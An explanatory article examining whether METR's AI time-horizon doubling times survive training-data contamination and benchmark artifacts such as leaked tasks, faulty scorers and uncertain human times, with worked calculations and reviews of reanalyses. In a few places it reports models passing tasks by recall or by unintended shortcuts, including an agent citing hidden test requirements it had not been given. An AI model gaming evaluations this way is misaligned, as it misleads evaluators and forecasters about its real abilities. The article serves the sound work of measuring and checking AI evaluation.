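# How robust AI time-horizon doubling times are to contamination and benchmark artifacts

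## What is a time horizon, and how is its doubling time estimated?

An AI model's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the doubling time, the period over which the time horizon of the best models doubles, had been roughly seven months since 2019.

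METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single test. New benchmarks were becoming too easy for the best models faster and faster, and researchers had no good way to compare scores across them, so they could not place GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) on one chart. METR used human working time as a common unit. Forecasters now extend the resulting trend line to estimate when AI systems will carry out projects of weeks or months, which requires the line to track ability. It may not do so entirely, because models may have seen some of the tasks in training, some tasks have faults, and the human times are partly guesses.

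### The tasks and the people who time them

METR's first task suite, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest 66 come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. These are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, which takes a person about three seconds, the model has to pick out the shell script from four file names: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md.

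HCAST supplies another 97 tasks, all of them software tasks, which take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. In a typical task from the middle of the range, which takes people 56 minutes, the model is given example files and must work out the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does the conversion.

The last seven tasks, each eight hours long, are from RE-Bench, a set of difficult problems in machine-learning research engineering. One eight-hour task that Kwa and colleagues describe, without saying which set it comes from, is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with a revised suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, which has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones.

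A human baseline is a timed attempt at a task by a skilled person. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current estimates. They made more than 800 attempts for the 2025 paper, taking 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on HCAST and RE-Bench, compared with 236 of 249 on the SWAA tasks.

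The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the arithmetic mean would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues had no baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so they used a researcher's estimate of the length.

These people start each task without prior knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project. METR thinks an expert who already knew the project would probably need less time.

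### From attempts to a horizon

METR tests AI agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. In the original paper, each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR now launches six runs per task. It counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For HCAST, that is the target score the human baseliners were trying to reach, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

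METR then fits one curve per model to all these results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit sets h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2. The model should therefore succeed half the time on tasks of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon.

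The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula makes the odds of success equal to (h/t)^β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h/4^(1/β). The 80% horizon therefore comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon and requires no further data.

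The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of 10.7 implies a β of about 0.58. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.5, and the curve predicts a 71% success rate on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks (calculated from the two published horizons).

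That curve is shallow compared with those of the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were only four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. When a curve is shallow, a few extra successes on long tasks can make the estimated 50% horizon much longer. The formula also assumes that difficulty for the model rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that this assumption does not hold between about 2 and 30 minutes.

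A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first suite, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The long tasks METR has in mind are like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them up.

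### From horizons to a doubling time

The second half of the calculation is simpler. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date on which its developer announced it, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so a single doubling time describes the whole trend.

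For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days. A rough calculation from the end points alone gives a similar figure. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. That 3,300-fold increase is a little under twelve doublings in about six years, or about one every six months. The same regression on 80% horizons, which are much shorter, gives 204 days.

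Kwa and colleagues measured the uncertainty in the 207-day doubling time with a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data. METR groups similar tasks into families. Each round of the bootstrap draws families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family in the same way, then draws runs within each task, and refits every curve and the trend line. Ten thousand rounds gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

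The three levels matter because ten variants of one problem carry less information than ten unrelated problems, so a bootstrap that ignored the families would give too narrow an interval. Even with all three levels, the interval covers only random variation in which tasks and runs were sampled. It would not widen if, for example, all the human times for long tasks were wrong.

With the release of TH1.1 in January 2026, METR published three more doubling times, for three starting dates.

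| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 (2025 paper) | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 3.4-fold |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values before 2023 | since 2019 | about 196 days | none given | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9-fold |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17-fold |

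The estimated doubling time depends on the starting date more than most people who quote a single figure acknowledge. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196-day figure combines old measurements with new ones. The 89-day figure implies the fastest growth, but it rests on the fewest models and is reported without an uncertainty interval. The 2025 paper already showed some sign of a faster recent trend, since o3 lay above the long-run line (p = 0.006). A straight-line fit assumes a constant growth rate, so acceleration shows up only when someone drops the early models and refits, which leaves fewer points each time. METR also calculated all three figures before March 2026, when it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the measured horizons.

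METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), presents new evaluations of public models. Since May, METR had warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but gives no new doubling time for them. It gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months, which converts to about 122 days. That is a fair round figure for TH1.1 since 2023, but the 2025 paper's estimate was seven months.

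### Contamination and benchmark artifacts

Contamination means that a model was trained on a test's tasks or their solutions, so its success may reflect recall. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, come from the public code repositories of large projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. The actual fix for an old bug is usually public too, and a model that had it in its training data might reproduce it from memory. If it did so on a one-hour task, the tester would record a success but learn very little about whether the model can do an hour of unfamiliar work.

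A benchmark artifact is a feature of the tasks, scoring, human times or statistics that shifts the measured horizon without any change in ability. When METR revised its suite, it found tasks with confusing descriptions, tasks that a model could easily pass by an unintended route, and errors in some scoring functions. If a scorer rejects correct solutions to a four-hour task, the measured horizon is too short for every model that can solve the task. The horizons of weaker models, which would have failed the task anyway, stay the same, so this kind of artifact affects old and new models differently.

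### Why forecasters care about the rate

Forecasting when models will manage month-long projects requires a starting point and a rate of growth. The starting point is uncertain, because one model's measured horizon is weak evidence. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

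The slope is steadier because the models share much of that noise. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If a suite happens to contain ones that are easy for AI, the measured horizons of all the models rise together, which moves the trend line up with little change in its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues said they trusted the trend more than any single horizon.

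An independent check from November 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis treating human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might change the doubling time.

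Exponential growth also limits how much an error in the measured horizon affects a forecast. If today's horizon is really half the measured one, the forecast slips by only one doubling time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of METR-style forecasts from November 2026, concedes that even a hundredfold discrepancy is only about seven doublings. Seven doublings take about four years at 207 days per doubling, or 20 months at 89.

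An error in the doubling time changes the forecast wait proportionally. Getting from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, which would take 3.7 years at 207 days each or 19 months at 89 days each. The critique's more serious objection is therefore about growth. Its comparison with data on how OpenAI's own researchers use AI suggests that the gap between benchmark horizons and real work is widening. If so, a one-off correction to the level of the horizons would not fix the forecasts.

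## When does a flaw in the tasks change the doubling time and not only the level?

A flaw in a task suite changes the doubling time only if it distorts the horizons of newer models more, or less, than those of older ones. Suppose the measured horizon is the true one multiplied by an inflation factor I. If I is 2, a model that can really handle two-hour tasks gets a measured horizon of four hours. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

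log₂ H(measured) = log₂ H(true) + log₂ I

A doubling time of D days means that log₂ H rises by 1/D per day, so the slopes add too:

1/D(measured) = 1/D(true) + g

Here I is the factor by which a flaw multiplies a model's measured horizon, and g is the daily rise in log₂ I. If a flaw doubles every model's measured horizon, the error is constant. I stays at 2 and g is zero, so the measured doubling time is correct even though every horizon is wrong. If the error grows, I rises with release date, so g is positive and the measured doubling time is too short. If I falls with release date, the measured doubling time is too long.

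If the true doubling time is 200 days, a flaw might leave the oldest model's measured time horizon unchanged and double the newest model's, with the inflation rising steadily in between. Over three years, or 1,095 days, the measured slope is then 1/200 + 1/1,095 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 169 days. The table shows the same calculation for other spans and for a flaw that fades.

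| Span of the fit | Measured, if inflation rises from 1x to 2x | Measured, if inflation falls from 2x to 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 183 days | 220 days |
| 3 years | 169 days | 245 days |
| 1 year | 129 days | 442 days |

The error is twofold in every row, but it changes the doubling time more in a short fit, which spans fewer true doublings. Short fits also contain fewer models. If only the newest of ten evenly spaced models has a doubled horizon, a three-year fit gives a doubling time of 184 days. If only the newest of four does, a one-year fit gives 134 days. Both figures are calculated for a least-squares line.

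METR's fits to shorter periods give shorter doubling times. In exploratory work for the 2025 paper, models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months, while models from 2024 alone gave about three. Real acceleration would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether it is an artifact. Some forecasters sensibly use a shorter fit anyway. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, uses METR's 131-day figure because the years since 2023 better match the period in which people have used frontier AI for research.

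The formula also gives the size of error needed to account for the whole acceleration. If the true doubling time had stayed at 207 days, inflation in the measured horizons would have had to grow about eightfold in three years to produce a measured doubling time of 131 days, or about 25-fold in two years to produce one of 89 days.

### How leaked tasks lengthen a horizon

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, according to METR (2026). As a deliberately bad case, suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length have leaked and that a model always passes them from memory. On the other 85% it succeeds with probability p, which falls with task length as usual. Its measured horizon is the length at which the two groups together give 50%:

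0.5 = 0.15 + 0.85p

This gives p = 0.41, so the model fails more often than it succeeds on clean tasks of this length. On METR's curve, that length is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the true horizon. For β = 0.6, typical of a model whose 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, the length is 1.8 times the true horizon. A true horizon of two hours would be measured as about three hours and 37 minutes.

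For a leaked share c, the inflation factor is (1 − 2c)^(−1/β). With the same β, a 5% leak multiplies the 50% horizon by 1.2 and a 30% leak multiplies it by 4.6. If half the tasks leaked, the overall success rate would never drop below 50%, so the model would have no finite 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is less sensitive, and the 15% leak multiplies it by 1.4.

This is a simplification, not a refit of METR's data. METR fits one logistic curve to all the tasks, and passes on leaked tasks would change the curve's slope as well as its crossing point. Real leaks also aren't spread evenly across task lengths. A leaked task that the model would have passed anyway adds nothing to its score.

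A leak that helps every model pass the same share of tasks can still produce a growing error if success curves get shallower over time. The models in the 2025 paper had steeper curves than the example. For a model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, β is about 0.86, and the same 15% leak inflates the horizon by only 1.5x. If the inflation rose from 1.5x to 1.8x over three years, a true doubling time of 200 days would be measured as 191 (arithmetic).

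### What each kind of error costs a forecast

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare how errors in the level and the slope of the trend affect a forecast. They start from o1, an OpenAI model whose 39-minute horizon is about eight doublings short of a working month. At the 218-day doubling time they use there, reaching a one-month horizon would take 4.8 years from o1's release. It would take 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if the true doubling time were twice as long. To cause the same 4.8-year delay, a constant error would have to overstate horizons about 256-fold (arithmetic).

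That comparison is correct, but it is between an ordinary error and an enormous one. To make a true doubling time of 436 days look like 218, inflation in the measured time horizon would have to grow almost sixfold every three years.

A growing error of the size in the first table distorts the forecast less. Suppose the newest model's measured horizon is eight doublings short of a month, but half of that horizon is inflation. The true horizon is then nine doublings short, and each doubling takes 200 days. If the inflation built up over a three-year fit, the forecaster expects eight doublings of 169 days each and predicts a one-month horizon 1.2 years too early. If it built up over a one-year fit, the prediction is 2.1 years too early. With a constant twofold error, it is only 0.55 years too early (all figures calculated from these assumptions).

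### Do the errors cancel?

METR trusts the slope more than the level on the grounds that models share much of their error, which amounts to expecting g to be close to zero.

A January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), which shares a main author with the 2025 paper, argues that even an error in human times that grew with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If human times were overestimated by a factor of two on the longest tasks relative to the shortest, one of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one (own calculation).

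The argument is weaker for recent models, which cover less of the range. The time horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is only 6.2 doublings. The same twofold error over that range would account for one of those doublings, making the true doubling time 19% longer than the measured one. The note in effect concedes this. Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, had observed that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the acceleration in 2025.

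Readers had told Witkin that flawed human times would only rescale the vertical axis. In *Against the METR graph*, he replies that the values are not "all compromised in the same way" and gives two reasons.

The first flaw is contamination. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Contamination would improve models' performance on those tasks and not on others.

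His second reason is that METR's baseliners, though experienced engineers, often worked outside their speciality. Specialists might finish the long tasks much sooner, but they couldn't do the very short ones much faster. If so, using specialists' times would narrow the range of task lengths and make the estimated doubling time longer.

An error changes the doubling time only if it varies with task length or release date. Being uneven across tasks is not enough. If the leaked tasks were spread evenly over all lengths, and every model had seen them and had an equally steep success curve, all the horizons would rise by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin is right that nobody can assume the errors cancel, but gives a reason to expect this kind of variation only for errors in human times, not for contamination.

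Suppose that 31% of the tasks (11 of 35 families) leaked, and that the newest models recall all of them while models from three years earlier recalled none. With β = 0.6, these assumptions imply that the newest horizons would be 5.2 times too long and that a true doubling time of 207 days would appear to be 143 days. That would account for most of the apparent acceleration since 2023. However, this scenario assumes total recall of all public tasks, and when METR removed those tasks from TH1.1, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%.

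There is little evidence for Witkin's second reason, and some of it suggests the opposite. He cites a small test in which METR gave software issues from its own code to both its maintainers and outside contractors. On three issues that took a maintainer five minutes, the contractors took 14 to 19 times as long. On one that took a maintainer 20 minutes, a contractor took about 5.5 times as long, and the fix wasn't good enough to accept without changes. These four tasks are therefore spread further apart when measured by the maintainers' times than by the contractors'. Four issues are too few to prove much, but they don't support the claim that expert times would compress the scale.

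### Which flaws grow, and in which direction?

Researchers disagree about whether contamination is getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites recent audits in which an agent stated hidden test requirements it had not been given in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. The newer agent kept following those requirements after the auditors changed the task to contradict them, which is hard to explain except by recall. An increase like this between successive models produces a growing error, but the evidence comes from one pair of agents.

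Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found the opposite trend. They tested whether a model could reproduce rare snippets from a code repository, a sign that it had trained on that repository. They also checked whether the fix for each benchmark bug was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. Removing the tasks that met both conditions lowered success rates by 40% in relative terms in 2023 but by only 5% in 2025. They infer that newer models generalize better. If a model can also solve the unleaked tasks, removing the leaked ones changes its success rate little. If time horizons followed the same pattern, the inflation would be shrinking, and true growth would be faster than measured growth.

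*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found no clear evidence that contamination raised later models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition from February 2025. It used scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, to predict scores on AIME 2025. Models released after the competition might have trained on its questions. Among 90 models, these later ones scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The analysis could still have missed modest contamination.

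The doubling time also depends on which tasks leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer people circulate them. Leaked easy tasks help weak models most, since strong models pass them anyway, and this would make growth look slower than it is. METR's suite doesn't fit this pattern, because all five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1 are public, and they are eight-hour tasks, where only the strongest models stand to gain.

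Developers can also inflate horizons even if no test tasks leak into training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that they are trying to improve on the kind of task METR uses. This is hard to avoid because, as METR's January note explains, any task that a program can grade can also be used for training, and developers now train heavily on such tasks. Models may therefore improve faster on these tasks than on the rest of software work. The measured doubling time would then be accurate for METR's suite but too short for software work as a whole.

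METR has already found and fixed one growing error. Its curve-fitting software contained a penalty that made every success curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The correction in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size that built up over three years would make a true doubling time of 200 days look like 189 (own calculation).

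The doubling time can also change because difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Measured horizons should therefore grow unusually fast while the best models are in the 2 to 30 minute range. The best models had passed that range by o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, so this effect can't explain rapid growth after that. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

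For most other flaws, nobody has measured how the effect changes with model release date, but the likely direction can be inferred from which models the flaw affects.

| Flaw | Models it affects most | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks that accumulate after tasks go online | Newer models, which train on later data | Too short |
| A suite built from tasks that current models fail | Models of that time, whose horizons look too short | Too short in fits that start with them |
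| Cheating that the scorer counts as success | Models skilled enough to find the shortcut | Too short |
| Scorers that reject correct solutions to long tasks | Stronger models, which lose real successes | Too long |
| Human times that leave out failed attempts | Stronger models, because long tasks look shorter than they are | Too long |
| Time spent reading instructions on short tasks | Weaker models, whose horizons look too long | Too long |

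The g terms of separate flaws add together. Two flaws that each grow to distort the measured time horizon by a factor of two over three years would shorten a 200-day doubling time to 146 days if both inflated the horizon. If one inflated it and the other deflated it, the doubling time would stay at 200 days.

Replying to readers at Transformer, Witkin wrote that METR's graph has so many flaws that it shouldn't change our beliefs at all. He accepts that AI is improving at software engineering but thinks the noise hides how fast. That goes too far for the long trend. Suppose the flaws together had inflated the newest horizons tenfold relative to the oldest. Over six years, the true doubling time would work out to about 300 days instead of 207, which is still rapid exponential growth. Over the two years since 2024, the same inflation would mean a true doubling time of 150 days instead of 89,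 and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

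## Does the trend hold on tasks kept private?

The most direct test for contamination is to remove every task a model could have trained on and measure the trend again. On the tasks that METR counts as private, a rough calculation gives a doubling time since 2023 of 153 days instead of 138, and one model accounts for almost all of the difference. But this result depends on METR's list of private tasks, and METR's staff have differed on which tasks count as private.

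### What counts as private?

HCAST supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, and its builders gave each task a privacy label. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) explains four of the labels. Its pseudonymous writer had contributed one task. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, replied with a count of the tasks under each label in that paper's suite. His count includes a fifth label, "semi-private", which neither he nor abstractapplic defined.

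| Label | Meaning | HCAST tasks in TH1 | Share (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | Only METR has seen and used the task | 32 | 35% |
| Semi-private | Not defined | 2 | 2% |
| Public problem | The task is online, but the solution isn't | 22 | 24% |
| Public solution | The task and its solution are both online | 17 | 19% |
| Easy to memorize | The solution is online and looks especially easy for a model to memorize | 18 | 20% |

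These add up to 91 tasks, but the paper lists 97 from HCAST. The other six may be tasks that Kwa and colleagues mention in a footnote: one from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and five about writing code that can withstand an adversary.

Kwa counted public solutions for 38% of the tasks and public problem statements for another 24%. Witkin's earlier tally of task families gave similar shares. Across all of HCAST, about 34% of tasks, or 64, have public solutions.

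Witkin was therefore about right on how many tasks were exposed. He also argued that memorization on this scale would make it impossible to tell whether a success shows real ability. That doesn't follow from the labels alone, because a model may not have trained on a public solution, or may have been able to solve the task without it.

Older models' horizons are less exposed to leaked tasks than newer models' horizons. GPT-3 passed 65% of its attempts on SWAA, the set of very short tasks, and none on HCAST. GPT-3.5 passed 95% on SWAA and 1% on HCAST. Their horizons therefore come almost entirely from SWAA, which METR wrote itself and has kept private apart from one task. Newer models' horizons depend on HCAST and RE-Bench. Leaked HCAST tasks can therefore lengthen only the newer models' horizons, which would make the estimated doubling time too short.

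In March 2026, METR counted the public tasks in TH1.1 and found a much lower share. Both the statement and the solution were public for 34 of 228 tasks (1 of 66 in SWAA, 28 of 157 in HCAST and all five in RE-Bench). METR called a task private if neither was public.

Kwa's and METR's counts can't be based on the same standard. Under the 2025 labels, 57 HCAST tasks were public in some way. METR removed only 15 tasks when it revised the suite, and two of those must have come from RE-Bench, which shrank from seven tasks to five. At least 44 of the 57 should therefore still be in TH1.1, and METR must now call at least 16 of them private, unless it rewrote or relabelled them (own calculation).

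RE-Bench's classification moved the other way, from "public problem" in 2025 to public solutions in the March count. Megan Kinniment of METR gave the 2025 rating because METR keeps the solutions in zip files to stop web scrapers from collecting them.

Perhaps the March count covers only tasks that METR has published. METR says every public listing includes a request not to train on the examples, which someone else's write-up of a hacking puzzle would be unlikely to include. But METR doesn't say the count is limited this way, its March note doesn't mention the 2025 labels, and no published source seems to reconcile the two counts. It is safest to assume the March results exclude the tasks METR has published, but not every task with a solution online.

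### The 2025 reanalysis

In May 2025, abstractapplic rebuilt METR's analysis, reproduced its main result and then restricted it to the fully private HCAST tasks. The forecast date for a one-month time horizon moved from before 2030 to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 if the fit used only models since GPT-4o (May 2024). Kinniment replied that if the results were really this sensitive to privacy, METR would need to rethink its tasks and its analysis.

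The problem was abstractapplic's filter, which removed the other two task sets because abstractapplic was unsure how private they were. SWAA should have stayed, since METR wrote it for the paper and hadn't published the problems. Removing it left no tasks shorter than a minute, so GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 failed every task and had no measurable horizon. Without those three models, the trend line covered two years instead of six.

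abstractapplic withdrew the 2039 date after restoring SWAA and the three models. The corrected forecast was mid-2030 for all models, half a year later than with the full suite. For models since GPT-4o, it was mid-2029, two years later than with the full suite.

A change of half a year is less than one doubling at the long-run rate. Two years is a much bigger change to a forecast that had pointed to about 2027, so the recent trend looked less secure than the long one. Contamination is also most likely in the recent trend. The task abstractapplic contributed dates from April 2024, so models before GPT-4o couldn't have trained on it, but later ones could. The trend appears to speed up around then.

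Kwa ran his own analysis with the fully private HCAST tasks, SWAA and RE-Bench, and found that the time horizon doubled roughly every eight months, compared with seven in the paper. The test wasn't strictly private, because RE-Bench was already public. That mattered little at the time, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4% of its RE-Bench attempts, so few successes could have come from a leak.

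When Kwa also left out SWAA and RE-Bench, his script failed with errors because the slope of the trend was sometimes negative. He suppressed the errors and extended the 2024–2025 trend, which gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to mid-2047 for reaching a one-month horizon. He reasonably called this consistent with the main result but "pretty uninformative".

### Why 32 tasks can't settle it

Kwa explained the loss of statistical power with two rough factors. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so going from 170 tasks to 32 makes the error bars √(170/32) = 2.3 times as wide. Without SWAA, the trend can start only with GPT-4, which leaves a third of the original range of release dates. The error in a line's slope is inversely proportional to that range, so this triples the error bars. Together, the two factors make them 6.9 times as wide.

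Applying that factor to the slopes behind the paper's interval of 166 to 240 days gives a range from 77 days to more than ten years (own calculation). The test was therefore too weak to detect serious contamination or rule it out.

METR had run into the same problem before publishing the paper. Kinniment described an early chart that used only HCAST tasks and a few models released within six months of each other. Extending that trend by 12 months gave a time horizon with a 95% interval from 30 minutes to two years. METR built SWAA for this reason.

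Kwa and colleagues also fit a trend to HCAST and RE-Bench tasks of every privacy level, using models from 2023 to 2025, and found a doubling time of 172 days. An earlier version of that fit had very wide error bars because it included only two models from 2023. Leaving out SWAA would therefore have made the first reanalysis unreliable even if every HCAST task had been private.

Having few tasks also makes the curve fitted to each model less reliable. Kwa noted that among the fully private tasks that take people less than an hour, it is hard to tell whether longer ones are harder for AI at all. If they aren't, a time horizon in that range doesn't mean much.

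SWAA restores precision by setting the early end of the trend line, so the long-run result depends on it. Kwa admits that SWAA has its own problems, including that Claude wrote many of its tasks, but he argues that GPT-2's and GPT-3's horizons are unlikely to be ten times longer or shorter on another benchmark. An error that large would change the doubling time but wouldn't remove the trend. If GPT-2's horizon were 20 seconds instead of two, a line from GPT-2 to o3 would double every 269 days instead of every 193 (own calculation), and growth since GPT-4 would stay the same.

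### METR's private-only comparison

By March 2026, METR had many more private tasks. Excluding the 34 tasks it counted as public left 65 SWAA tasks and 129 HCAST tasks, and METR refitted each model's curve on these 194. Most 50% horizons were within 5–10% of their old values, and some went up. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

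To find the cause, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model didn't always pass.

| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 success | Opus 4.6 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into an effective chatbot | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best design for a large training run from small ones | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
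| Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Work out a hidden function (symbolic regression) | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Answer a local-research question | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. These few tasks have a large effect because TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and five of them are from RE-Bench. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families. Judging by their names, the RE-Bench tasks seem to be families of one, so each would count in full.

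When METR asked whether Opus 4.6 had trained on these tasks, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized information about the RE-Bench tasks. Another explanation is that these tasks all involve optimization, such as making a program faster or a model more accurate, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that. METR cites the model's results on similar tasks in Anthropic's model card. It considers the RE-Bench scores legitimate and thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

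METR is probably right, but its evidence varies in strength. Anthropic's answer is a developer's statement about its own training data and may not cover copies of the tasks that nobody noticed. METR doesn't describe its memorization checks in any detail. The results on other optimization tasks are more convincing, because memorizing RE-Bench solutions wouldn't help much with different problems.

The size of the drop doesn't show whether a model remembered the solutions or worked them out, because removing tasks it passes lowers its horizon either way. With the public tasks included, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 1.7 times as long as without them, and its 80% horizon is about 1.4 times as long, at roughly 70 minutes instead of 51 (calculated from METR's published adjustments). If 15% of the tasks had leaked and a model always passed them, the factors would be very similar, at 1.8 and 1.4.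 Opus 4.6 passed the RE-Bench tasks almost every time, whether through memory or skill.

In METR's result, the 80% horizon moved more than the 50% horizon for most models, and for many recent models the 80% horizon went down. A leak spread evenly over all task lengths would instead affect the 50% horizon more. The public tasks may include many that recent models pass reliably, either from memory or because the tasks are easy. METR doesn't give a private-only doubling time for 80% horizons, so we don't know whether this affects the 80% trend.

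The lengths of the long private tasks may also be less reliable than those of the public ones. When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1, it said that it had human baselines for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. RE-Bench, which is public, has five tasks, all eight hours long and all attempted by people. If these are the same five, the length of every long private task was estimated rather than measured, and the 7-hour figure for Opus 4.6 relies on those estimates.

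### What the drop does to the doubling time

METR didn't publish a private-only doubling time, but a line between two models gives an approximate one:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(newer horizon / older horizon)

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a measured time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out 1,059 days later. Its horizon is 719 minutes on all tasks, which is 205 times GPT-4's, or 7.7 doublings, and 431 minutes on private tasks, or 6.9 doublings. The table's second row repeats the calculation starting from GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes on TH1.1.

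| Line to Claude Opus 4.6 from | All tasks | METR's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 138 days | 153 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88 days | 98 days |

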